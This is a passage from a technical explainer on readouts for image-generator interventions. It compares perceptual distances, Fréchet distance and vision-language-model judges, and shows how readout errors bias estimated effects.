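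Fitting the weights raised agreement with people's judgments only slightly, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, depending on the network. When the team retrained the whole network on the judgments, agreement rose for the artificial distortions but fell for the real outputs. A distance that agrees well with people on one kind of change may therefore not do so on another.

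The best weights also depend on whose judgments they should match. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *CLPIPS*, asked 20 people to recreate target pictures by refining prompts for an image generator, then to rank their attempts by similarity to the target. They point out that standard LPIPS uses the same scale for everybody, whether a person cares most about colour, composition or content. Refitting only the LPIPS weights to these rankings brought the distance closer to the participants' judgments.

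### DreamSim

DreamSim, a distance from 2023, compares whole images. It combines embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image, from several networks. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) gives the formula as

D(x, x') = 1 − cos(E(x), E(x')),

where E(x) is the combined embedding of image x.

DreamSim's developers tuned these embeddings on human judgments of synthetic images. Their dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 sets of three images, 2,120 of which form the test set (*DiffSim*, 2024). As in BAPPS, people chose which of two variations was closer to a reference image (*LipSim*, 2023). The variations in NIGHTS differed in things like layout, object pose and content, while those in BAPPS differed mostly in noise, blur and similar distortions.

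DreamSim compares embeddings that each summarise a whole image, so it doesn't compare the images position by position. Wickrema and colleagues tested four measures and found that trimming the edges of photographs affected DreamSim least.

The difference is especially clear for textures. In *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, Zhao and Simoncelli (2026) took thousands of random crops from each of nine textures, such as grass, pebbles and cloth. They expected two crops of the same real texture to be closer together than a real crop and a generated imitation. DreamSim gave that result for seven of the nine textures and LPIPS for none, though the gaps between the LPIPS values were mostly small. For pebbles, the average LPIPS distance was 0.44 between two real crops and about the same between a real crop and an imitation.

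LPIPS can exaggerate differences between outputs that contain hair, grass or leaves. If an intervention redraws every strand of hair in a slightly different place, LPIPS can be large even if a viewer sees the same hairstyle. The DreamSim distance would probably stay small.

### Agreement with people on different tests

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, tested LPIPS and DreamSim on both datasets and on new sets of three generated images, where people picked the image in each set that looked most different overall. They also tested TPIPS, their new distance that takes a text prompt, using the prompt "overall" for this comparison.

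| Distance | BAPPS | NIGHTS | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| TPIPS | 67.3% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

Each distance has the highest agreement on the judgments it was designed for, although DreamSim trails on BAPPS by an amount well within the margin of error. DreamSim is the better general choice of the two older distances because it matches LPIPS on small distortions and does much better on larger differences. Percentages in different columns aren't comparable, partly because guessing scores 50% on the first two tests and 33% on the last.

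Pixel distance can be useless for predicting whether people will see two whole scenes as the same. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as an original. PSNR, which is computed from pixel differences, was almost identical for scenes judged "same" and "different", but low DreamSim distances did predict "same" judgments.

A distance that agrees more closely with people can be worse for measuring side effects, because people often overlook changes in the background and the distance will also be small for those changes. Wickrema and colleagues damaged either the foreground or the background of about 500 photographs. DreamSim's similarity score fell more when the damage was in the foreground, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS varied mostly with the size of the damaged area. The researchers consider DreamSim's behaviour closer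 to human judgment, though they collected no ratings to confirm it. LPIPS may therefore be better for detecting a warmer background, and DreamSim for estimating whether a viewer would care.

### How much changed, but not what

LPIPS averages over positions, so in the invented eyeglasses example each part of the picture contributes roughly its share of the area multiplied by the average difference there. (The split isn't this clean in practice, because features in later layers depend on the surrounding area.) Suppose the numbers are as follows, with the rest of the picture unchanged:

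| Part of the picture | Share of area | Average difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 5% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Older-looking skin | 25% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Warmer background | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.15 |

Only a fifth of the total distance of 0.15 comes from the glasses, and two thirds comes from the background. A researcher who reported 0.15 as the strength of the eyeglasses effect would mostly be reporting an unintended change in the background.

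Comparing directions by distance makes this problem worse. A direction that adds the same glasses and changes nothing else would have a distance of 0.03 and look five times weaker, even though it is a much better eyeglasses direction. Another direction might add no glasses but change the background colour by 0.30 over half the picture, and its distance would also be 0.15.

A perceptual distance averaged over the whole image can be close to zero even when a small edit changes the meaning a lot. If a latent closes a person's eyes, the change might cover 1% of the image with an average difference of 0.50 in that area, which gives an overall distance of 0.005. Anyone comparing the two images would notice the change, but a researcher who treated distances below 0.01 as "no effect" would discard the latent.

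### Why a distance needs a control of equal size

Changes that cancel out in an average score difference remain in an average distance, and a short calculation shows how much they add. Suppose an intervention changes feature i by a_i on average, with a variance of σ_i² from face to face. The average signed change is a_i. The average squared distance is

Σ_i (a_i² + σ_i²).

If the intervention has no consistent effect, every a_i is zero. As researchers add seeds, the average signed change then approaches zero, but the average distance approaches Σ_i σ_i², which is positive. Testing whether the average distance is greater than zero is therefore almost pointless.

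Researchers need to know instead how large a distance an arbitrary intervention of the same size produces. For a direction n, they can draw random directions u of the same length, apply the same step α to the same seeds, and compare

E[d(x, g(z + αn))] with E[d(x, g(z + αu))].

The eyeglasses direction's distance of 0.15 is unremarkable if random directions average 0.14, but if they average 0.03, the eyeglasses direction changes the picture much more than a typical random direction does. Even then, we can't tell from the distances whether the change involves glasses.

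Comparing steps of equal size can be misleading, though. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any particular direction by only about 1/√512, or 4%. If a generator responds strongly to just a few directions, random ones will hardly change the picture, and any direction chosen for its large effect will change it more. Matching the size of the change in the output is a stricter test. Researchers can lengthen the random steps until they also produce a distance of 0.15, then compare the change in an eyeglasses score. Very long random steps may ruin the picture, as Haas and colleagues saw. In that case, directions for other attributes, such as smiling, make a better control.

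### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance compares two sets of images, with no need for pairs. A network turns each image into a list of features, and the calculation summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions. The distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In the common version, FID, the features come from Inception, a network trained to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection.

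With a single feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is apparent age, with a standard deviation of 12 years:

- If an intervention makes every face three years older, the mean moves by 3 and the spread stays the same, so the distance is 9.
- If it makes a random half of the faces five years older and the rest five years younger, the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises to 13, so the distance is only 1. The average squared change within pairs is 25.
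- If it turns every young face into an old one and every old face into a young one, both sets can contain the same ages, and the distance can be zero.

Fréchet distance can therefore miss large changes to individual images. Researchers usually use it to measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real photographs.

#### Repairing a generator

Bau and colleagues used it for this purpose. Some images from their generators contained visible flaws, or artifacts. The team looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and flagged 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts. This took about ten minutes. They then switched those units off. As a control, they switched off 20 random units.

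| Images | FID (lower is closer to real photographs) | People preferring the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| Flagged units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| Random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

For the FID, they generated 10,000 images that strongly activated the flagged units and compared them with 50,000 real ones. For the last column, they collected 20,000 judgments of whether the altered image looked more realistic than the original.

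In the control, switching off 20 random units changed neither measure, which rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units makes the images smoother and improves the FID. The control matched the number of units but probably not the size of the disturbance, because the team had selected images in which the flagged units were highly active. This matters little here, because a larger random disturbance would be more likely to spoil the images than to repair them.

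The two readouts also support each other. People could have preferred smoother images with less detail, and a general shift in colour could have lowered the FID. It's much less likely that both would improve for unrelated reasons. Neither measure identifies what disappeared from the images, so the team looked at the images to find out.

Fréchet distance was less successful at finding the units in the first place. The team computed an FID for each unit from the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the worst FID, only 10 were among the 20 that a person had flagged in ten minutes. Random guessing would have found about one, so FID does contain information about artifacts. But a set of images can also have a poor FID because they are unusual in some harmless way, and artifacts that occupy a small part of the picture may hardly affect the score.

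#### Changing one attribute of a face at a time

Any distance based on a network depends on what the network learned to distinguish. Kabra and Balakrishnan measured this for faces in *F?D* (2024). They started with 1,427 synthetic faces that had light skin, short hair and no glasses or hats. For each of eight attributes, they made a second version of every face, changing only that attribute as far as possible. They then built pairs of sets in which the share of faces with the attribute differed by 0% to 100%, and computed the Fréchet distance between the sets in each pair using features from six networks.

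In another test, they blurred one region at a time, such as the eyes or mouth, in real photographs. The main results were:

| Network | Trained to | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Classify ImageNet photographs | Hats | Wrinkled or smooth skin, face shape, frowning, blurred eyes |
| SwAV | Match crops of ImageNet photographs | Hats | The same, and blurred nose or mouth |
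| SwAV for faces | Match crops of face photographs | Skin tone and texture, accessories | Hair length, blurred eyes, nose or mouth |
| FairFace | Classify race, age and gender | Skin tone and texture, accessories, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose or mouth |
| ArcFace | Recognise a person | Skin tone and texture, accessories, blurred eyes, nose or mouth | Hair length |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | All attributes and regions tested | |

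You'd expect a distance to respond more to a hat than to a few wrinkles, because a hat covers more of the picture. But the area of the edit can't explain why the six networks responded so differently to the same images. Kabra and Balakrishnan think they differed because of what each network learned to do. For example, hair length helps to classify gender but not to recognise a person whose hairstyle changes.

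The edited faces came partly from latent interventions, which have side effects. Kabra and Balakrishnan acknowledge that isolating one attribute is difficult. If adding a hat also changed the lighting, for instance, some of the response attributed to the hat was a response to the lighting.

Wrinkles barely affect Inception's features, so the ageing in the eyeglasses example would probably change a distance based on them very little. Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend CLIP's features for faces. That is sensible for detecting side effects of any kind, but when a distance responds to everything, it is even harder to tell which change caused it.

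### Face-identity distance

Face recognition networks such as ArcFace also provide a distance for single pairs of images. They give photographs of the same person similar embeddings, whatever the lighting or pose. Researchers embed both images of an output pair and compute the distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. A small distance is supposed to mean that the intervention changed the face without turning it into somebody else.

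Kabra and Balakrishnan found that ArcFace's features respond to accessories and skin texture. They compared sets of images rather than pairs, but their result suggests that in the invented example, both the glasses and the ageing would raise the identity distance. The glasses, which are the target effect, would then count as a failure to preserve identity, as may have happened with Shen and colleagues' eyeglasses direction. Changing the person's hairstyle completely might raise the distance less.

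Photographs of real people with and without glasses can help interpret the identity distance. If putting on glasses typically produces a distance of 0.20, a distance of 0.22 for the output pairs is weak evidence that the latent changes who the person is.

### A distance in a named respect

Two images can be similar in one way and different in another. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. LPIPS and DreamSim return a single number for each pair of images. TPIPS, the text-prompted distance, lets the user name which aspect to compare, such as "lighting" or "cat pose".

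To train it, Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgments on 24,342 sets of three generated images. For each named aspect, five people picked the image that differed most from the other two. The model is a vision-language model that takes the prompt c and two images i and j, and returns a similarity s_ij(c). If images 1 and 2 are very similar in the named respect, image 3 is probably the odd one out, so the similarity of each pair serves as the score for the remaining image:

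P(3 is the odd one out) = e^(s₁₂/τ) / (e^(s₁₂/τ) + e^(s₁₃/τ) + e^(s₂₃/τ)).

The constant τ controls how sharply the probability changes with differences in similarity. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the share of people who chose each image.

The team also tested it on the outputs of image-editing models that were not part of the training data. People saw an original with two edited versions and chose the version closer to the original in a named respect. The table gives the agreement with people on both tasks:

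| Readout | Odd one out | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 62.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% | 72.5% |

Two people agreed 67.5% of the time on the odd-one-out task, so TPIPS comes close to human agreement on images like those it was trained on. It fell further short on four kinds of output from unfamiliar algorithms, including edited images, where it reached 79.3%, about 10 points below the agreement between people.

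A video of a camera moving around a teacup shows the effect of the prompt. Overall similarity to the first frame mostly followed the camera angle and the sunlight. With the prompt "number of cups", similarity hardly changed. With "number of spoons", it dropped when the cup hid the spoon, and with "cup handle position", it changed a great deal as the handle moved from one side to the other.

This answers much of the objection that a distance doesn't show what changed. For the eyeglasses direction, a researcher could ask separately about eyewear, apparent age and background colour, and get three numbers instead of the single 0.15. But the researcher still has to think of the aspects, and if nobody asks about earrings, the three numbers won't show that the direction adds them.

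Distances measured with a prompt are also unsigned. A low similarity in "apparent age" could mean the face became older or younger, so random variation still can't cancel out over many seeds. The control with random directions of equal size is still necessary, and it must use the same prompts as the eyeglasses direction.

The TPIPS score for one named aspect can also depend on other aspects. When prompted to compare the number of objects, TPIPS rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two other things, though the number was the same. Glasses could likewise lower the similarity in "apparent age" even if the skin did not change. An age classifier has the same problem, and pasting frames onto unedited faces would test for it in TPIPS too.

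It may also miss subtle side effects. Wang and colleagues wanted differences that people could judge reliably, so they wrote their image-generation instructions to produce variations distinguishable at a glance. Making a face look three years older is a much smaller change. They also used vision-language models to propose the aspects for people to judge, and they warn that the resulting lists can systematically omit aspects that such models fail to detect.

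## Vision-language models as readouts

TPIPS can compare two images in any respect, but the user must specify which. With a general vision-language model, researchers can instead show it both images and ask what is different. In practice they mostly ask narrower questions, and the form of the question limits what the answer can reveal.

### Closed and open questions

Three kinds of question are common. For the invented eyeglasses direction, examples would be:

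- "Is this person wearing glasses?", asked about one image at a time.
- "Does this person look closer to 35 or to 40?", which offers two values for one image.
- "List every difference between these two images."

The first two are closed questions, because the researcher fixes the possible answers before generating any images. Like a rating form, a list of closed questions covers only the attributes it names, though it is easy to add more. If the direction also adds earrings and no question mentions them, the answers can't reveal it. The request for every difference is open, so it can turn up a side effect nobody suspected.

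An intervention can also pass a closed question by making the wrong change. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained small additions to a diffusion model's weights to push its images towards attributes such as "pencil sketch" or "rain". This changes weights rather than latents, but the readout works the same way. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna then answered a yes/no question about each image. For one attribute, the question was whether the image was minimal, with a plain, empty background. The answer was "yes" for 41% to 66% of the images from one comparison method, depending on how much overall change the researchers allowed. By looking at the image they show as an example, the researchers found that the method had replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display.

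Researchers can also ask a model an open question about many images at once. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) defines a task in which a model must give a description that is truer of one set of images than of another. If both sets show horses but one comes entirely from races, "horse racing events" is a good answer. If one set contains altered images and the other contains the unaltered ones, the answer should describe a consistent effect of the intervention. But this method ignores which altered image came from which original, so, like Fréchet distance, it could miss opposite changes in different faces.

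### Picking the real difference from four statements

Questions about two images can be multiple choice. *VDiff-Bench*, from September 2026, shows a model both images with four statements and asks which one describes a real difference. One statement is true, two are plausible but false, and the fourth is that there is no difference. The paper tests eleven models on 1,756 such questions about 1,543 image pairs.

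The questions cover ten kinds of change. Five are semantic: position, motion, the colour of one region, objects appearing or disappearing, and objects changing size or being replaced. One is written text, and the other four are low-level changes in noise or resolution, texture, overall colour, and lighting. Many of the low-level changes are slight. For example, the researchers changed overall colour by shifting each channel by at most 12 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is a reasonable approximation of a "slightly warmer" picture.

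The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. The last column gives the percentage of questions, out of all 1,756, on which the model wrongly chose "no difference".

| Model | Semantic | Noise | Texture | Overall colour | Lighting | "No difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 3.4 |
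| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.1 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.0 | 5.3 | 15.3 | 87.1 | 55.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 44.6 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.5 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 18.5 | 43.1 |

The strongest models handle low-level changes about as well as semantic ones. The three small open models in the test, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly fail on low-level changes, answering "no difference" to 51% to 81% of the questions about them. Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, did well on overall colour but answered "no difference" for 79% of the noisy pairs and 72% of the pairs with altered texture, so size doesn't fully explain the failures. Some vision-language models can detect a change such as a warmer background, but a researcher has to check the particular model on the particular kind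 of change.

No model exceeded 79.6% accuracy on objects that appear or disappear, but many of the image pairs are deliberately hard, such as surveillance footage in which two small figures vanish, or children's spot-the-difference puzzles. An earring that appears in a large portrait should be easier to find than these changes.

The semantic scores may also be a little too high. A method that never sees the images and guesses from the capitalisation and punctuation of the four statements correctly answered 61% of the questions about appearing or disappearing objects and 58% of those about position, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored only 27% to 33% on the low-level changes, so these cues can't explain the strong models' results there.

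For measuring interventions, the test has two important limits. First, the true statement is always among the options, so the model only has to confirm that the colours have shifted, which is easier than mentioning the shift unprompted. Second, every pair differs, so a model that never answers "no difference" would have a perfect record in the last column, yet it would wrongly report a change for every unchanged pair. Catch trials with unchanged pairs are therefore as necessary for models as for human raters.

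### Listing every difference

Yosef and colleagues asked the open question in June 2025. Their human annotators had listed six differences per edited image on average. The models listed between 1 and 3.1. The researchers used two measures to compare the lists:

- The match rate is the share of the differences listed by people that the model also listed.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the differences listed by the model that no person had listed.

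| Model | Differences listed | Match rate | Hallucination rate | Found no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 12% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 | 12% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.0 | 8% | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 2.5 | 8% | 78% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3 | 3.1 | 7% | 87% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o listed 1.8 differences on average, and 40% of them matched something on the human list. That is about 0.7 correct differences out of six, or 12%. InternVL3 listed the most differences but matched the fewest, so listing more didn't help. GPT-4o, the best model, described even the main change correctly for only 39% of the edits.

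Some of the unmatched differences may not be hallucinations. People also overlook changes, especially in backgrounds, so a model could correctly report a change that the annotators missed. The matching was also strict about the type of change and relied on GPT-4o to decide whether two descriptions referred to similar objects.

Most models reported no difference up to three times as often for edits that suited the scene as for edits that looked out of place. Yosef and colleagues suggest that the models respond more to flaws in the meaning of a picture than to changes in its pixels. Side effects such as the ageing that comes with glasses also suit the scene, so these models would probably not report them.

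These models are old by now. The GPT and Gemini versions date from August 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 from 2025. Some evidence suggests that newer models do much better. VDiff-Bench reports that Gemini 3.5, given examples from an earlier test with simple computer-drawn scenes, described all the differences correctly, including shifts in camera angle that the official answers had left out. But these were only a few examples, and such simple scenes are much easier to compare than photographs with six differences.

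It is also hard to test whether a model's list of differences is complete, because someone must first identify everything that changed. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) includes human-written descriptions for 1,200 pairs of similar images, but the instructions asked for at least one difference, not all of them. A model could match such a description perfectly and still omit most of the changes. A readout of side effects needs to be complete, and there is little evidence on how complete current models' lists are.

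### Animals with an extra leg

A vision-language model learns from text as well as images, so it can often guess an answer from what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the picture contradicts the usual answer. They used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini how many legs each animal had.

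All five models answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the animals with an extra leg was 2.1%. Across all seven kinds of picture, which included similarly altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images, 75.7% of the models' answers were the ones that would have been correct before the change.

Asking a yes/no question helped only a little. On questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", adapted to each subject, accuracy fell from 100% on the original pictures to 25% on the altered ones. Researchers use this same form of question to score images one at a time.

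The extra legs were visible enough that a simple classifier could count them from the output of the models' image encoders with 95% accuracy. Familiar surroundings seem to be part of the problem, since removing the background raised the models' average counting accuracy from 17% to 38%. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image made little difference.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced the same failure inside a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took 197 matched pairs from Vo and colleagues' collection, each with a normal image, an altered version and one question about both. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the altered image as for the normal one. If the pairs had been outputs generated without and with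 an intervention, the readout would have detected almost no effect, even though the intervention worked every time.

The team then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct count from the model's internal activations at each layer. In half of the cases where the model gave the usual count, a probe put more than 50% probability on the true count at some intermediate layer, so the model's activations contained information about the extra leg that didn't determine its answer.

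#### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also tested three small open models on twelve standard tests, blurring the images step by step until nobody could make out the outlines of objects, and recorded which answers never changed. On a test of whether named objects are present, about half of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and 93% of those were correct. Some may have been lucky guesses, since the only options were yes and no. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the details in the picture.

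A simple way to check the answers to a closed question is to blur the altered images heavily and ask again. If the model still answers "yes, the person is wearing glasses" for most of the faces, it is basing its answers on something other than the glasses.

#### Newer models

The models in these two studies are small or more than a year old. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 554 pairs of normal and altered images, with alterations such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People chose the right count for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones, while the models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%.

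That is far better than 2%, though the studies used different images and question formats, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress. Accuracy still dropped a lot on altered images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones. The best result on altered images was 64.6%, from the open model Gemma-4-31B. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual count, so the models weren't just miscounting.

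The models gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when one had been added (22% to 36%). Warning them that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Alzahrani and colleagues ran their main tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of the models added only 3.8 points.

Accuracy on altered images also varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other bugs to 82% for houses. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found an even wider range for GPT-5. On altered images, the model correctly answered 15% of counting questions, 58% of questions about whether something was present, and 85% of questions about industrial images. It did better on the altered industrial images than on the originals.

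#### Interventions that produce unusual images

Interventions often produce unrealistic images. Forcing a unit to a high value or moving far along a latent direction can produce a horse with five legs or a bicycle without handlebars. A vision-language model is most likely to answer incorrectly on images like these, giving the answer for a normal object, such as four legs for the horse.

Suppose switching off a feature removes one wheel from every car, but the vision-language model still reports the usual number of wheels for 65% of the altered cars. The measured success rate would be at most 35%, even though the intervention worked every time. Another feature that paints every car red might score close to 100%, and would seem more reliable only because red cars are more common than three-wheeled ones. The same error can hide side effects. If the eyeglasses direction also gave some people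 six fingers, the vision-language model might well still count five.

Removal experiments are more vulnerable than additions to errors caused by a vision-language model's expectations about what objects usually look like. A perceptual distance does not depend on how many wheels a car should have, so it can flag possible errors. If the distance shows a clear change in the region where the wheel was but the model's answer stays the same, a person should look at the images.

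Models missed changes that look wrong in the counting studies, whereas Yosef and colleagues found that they more often missed changes that suited the scene. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the counting studies, the model got one image and a question with a well-known answer, and the animal was still easy to recognise despite its extra leg. In the editing study, the model got both images, and the question had no well-known answer. Showing both images might therefore reduce the counting errors too, but the three counting studies didn't test this because they asked about each image separately.

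### Labels that change with irrelevant context

The wording around a question can affect the answer too. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin et al., September 2026) tested this by having vision-language models label how figuratively each of 200 sentences used a phrase like "kicked the bucket". The researchers sometimes added an image of the meaning used in the sentence and sometimes one of the opposite meaning, and told the model to ignore it. The sentence stayed the same, so the label should not have changed.

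Across thirteen models, adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. For comparison, keeping the image and deleting only the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. The models used no random sampling, so the changes didn't come from rerunning them.

When the matching and misleading images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were towards what the misleading image showed. Overall agreement with human annotators barely changed, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one. The images changed which sentences the models labelled correctly but had little effect on the total, so a test of overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

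These models labelled sentences, so the figures may not carry over to models that judge images. But researchers who use a vision-language model as a readout often give it extra material, such as the generator's prompt, reference images or several questions at once. This material should be identical for both images, x and x', because a difference in it may be enough to change some of the labels. A researcher can also repeat part of the measurement without the extra material and count how many individual labels change, since the average may hide these changes.

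### Judging whether an attribute followed a swapped component

In a second experiment from their November 2026 paper, Yamamoto and colleagues used a closed question to test which parts of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium control an attribute. They generated two images from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one value, such as "red door" and "blue door". They then generated the first image again, but at each of the 28 denoising steps they replaced the outputs of a few components with the outputs those components had produced for the second image. If the door turns blue, those components presumably help determine its colour.

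The team chose which components to swap from 1,375 candidates, mostly attention heads, which move information between parts of the image and the prompt. They used a language model that they had trained to answer questions about the final image from the generator's activations at an early step. With gradients, they estimated how much each component affected this model's answers, and they swapped the components with the highest scores. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary vision-language model that was given a preview of the unfinished image, and they also swapped random components of the same types.

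The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, received only the image made with the swapped components and had to choose between the two values, as in "What color is the door of the building: red or blue?" The order of the options varied, so a bias toward the first option couldn't favour one value.

A two-way choice always returns one of its two values, even if the image is pure noise. If swaps ruined half of the images and the judge guessed at random on those, a quarter of all swaps would count as successes by chance. To address this, the team used a separate call to the same model. They gave the model the two original images followed by the new one, and had it classify the new one as "ok", "degraded" or "broken". A broken image, with no recognisable object or scene, counted as a failure whatever the answer to the first question. A degraded image, with visible artifacts over a recognisable scene, could still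 count as a success.

The experiment covered 16 pairs for each of five attributes: rendering style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour. The table gives the number of successes out of 80.

| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Model viewing the preview | 26 | 31 | 47 | 48 |
| Model reading the activations | 45 | 52 | 65 | 69 |

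Swapping 32 of 1,375 components changed the attribute in 86% of cases, and the random control shows that disturbing an arbitrary set of 32 is not enough to do this. The advantage of reading the activations over the preview method varied by attribute. The two methods tied on door colour at both 16 and 32 components, but for rendering style with 32 components, reading the activations succeeded in 14 of 16 pairs and the preview method in 2.

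The judge was probably fairly reliable for these attributes. Red and blue doors are both common, so the judge had no obvious reason to expect one over the other, and the experiment included only pairs for which GPT-5.6 Luna had identified both original values correctly. It is less clear what happened when a swap produced neither value. In a related experiment, an intervention on the wrong components turned a door white, and a judge that could answer only "red" or "blue" would have to mislabel it.

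Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the judge against people. They repeated another part of their evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna on more than 90% of answers, but that part compared written answers with reference answers and involved no images. GPT-5.6 Luna had also written the questions and answers used to train the method that did best in the table. The scoring is only partly circular, since the trained model only chose the components and the judge was given real images. Still, the trained model and the judge could make the same mistake about what "wet" looks like, and having people label some of the 80 images would help rule that out.

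The success rate doesn't measure side effects. A swap that turned the door blue but also moved the house from a street to a forest would count as a full success. The judge's reply also included the subject type, rendering style, camera framing and whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, but the team used only the answer about the target attribute. Comparing the other answers before and after each swap would have caught some side effects with little extra work, though not the move to the forest, because both scenes are outdoors.

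## How a readout's errors change the estimated effect

Averaging over thousands of output pairs removes a readout's random errors, and comparing images with and without the intervention removes some of the others. But this works only if the readout makes errors at the same rates on both sets of images. If the intervention changes those rates, the estimate can show an effect that doesn't exist or get the direction of a real one wrong.

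### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe the errors of a readout that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a face looks over 50. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of "yes" answers among faces that look over 50, and specificity (Sp) is the share of "no" answers among all other faces. A face counts as looking over 50 if careful viewers would say it does.

Suppose a share p of the images truly has the attribute. The readout answers "yes" for a share Se of those images and, wrongly, for a share 1 − Sp of the rest. The measured rate is therefore

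q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1)·p + (1 − Sp).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for medical tests. The factor Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that returns "yes" equally often whether or not the attribute is present.

Now suppose an intervention changes the true rate from p to p', while the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The term 1 − Sp cancels in the difference, which leaves

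q' − q = (Se + Sp − 1)(p' − p).

For example, an age direction might raise the true rate from 0.2 to 0.5. With a readout that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the measured rate would rise from 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. The measured effect would be 0.21, which is 0.7 times the true effect of 0.30.

Constant error rates shrink a measured effect but can't create one. If J is positive, scoring two directions with the same readout also ranks their effects correctly. Comparing effects on different attributes is less reliable because J can differ between them. If J is 0.95 for eyeglasses and 0.5 for age, two true effects of 0.30 are measured as 0.285 and 0.15, so the effect on age looks about half as large as the effect on eyeglasses.

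A single rate can be further off than a difference, because the term 1 − Sp doesn't cancel. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had workers label about 9,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and found that 64.2% looked female. A classifier with 97% accuracy gave 61.0%. Its J was 0.93, so it would shrink the difference between two sets of faces by only 7% if its error rates were the same for both.

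### When the intervention changes the errors

Let Se' and Sp' be the sensitivity and specificity on the altered images. The measured effect then has three parts:

q' − q = (Se' + Sp' − 1)(p' − p) + (Se' − Se)·p + (Sp − Sp')(1 − p).

The first part is the true effect, shrunk as before. The other two parts are changes in the readout's results that would occur even if the attribute stayed the same.

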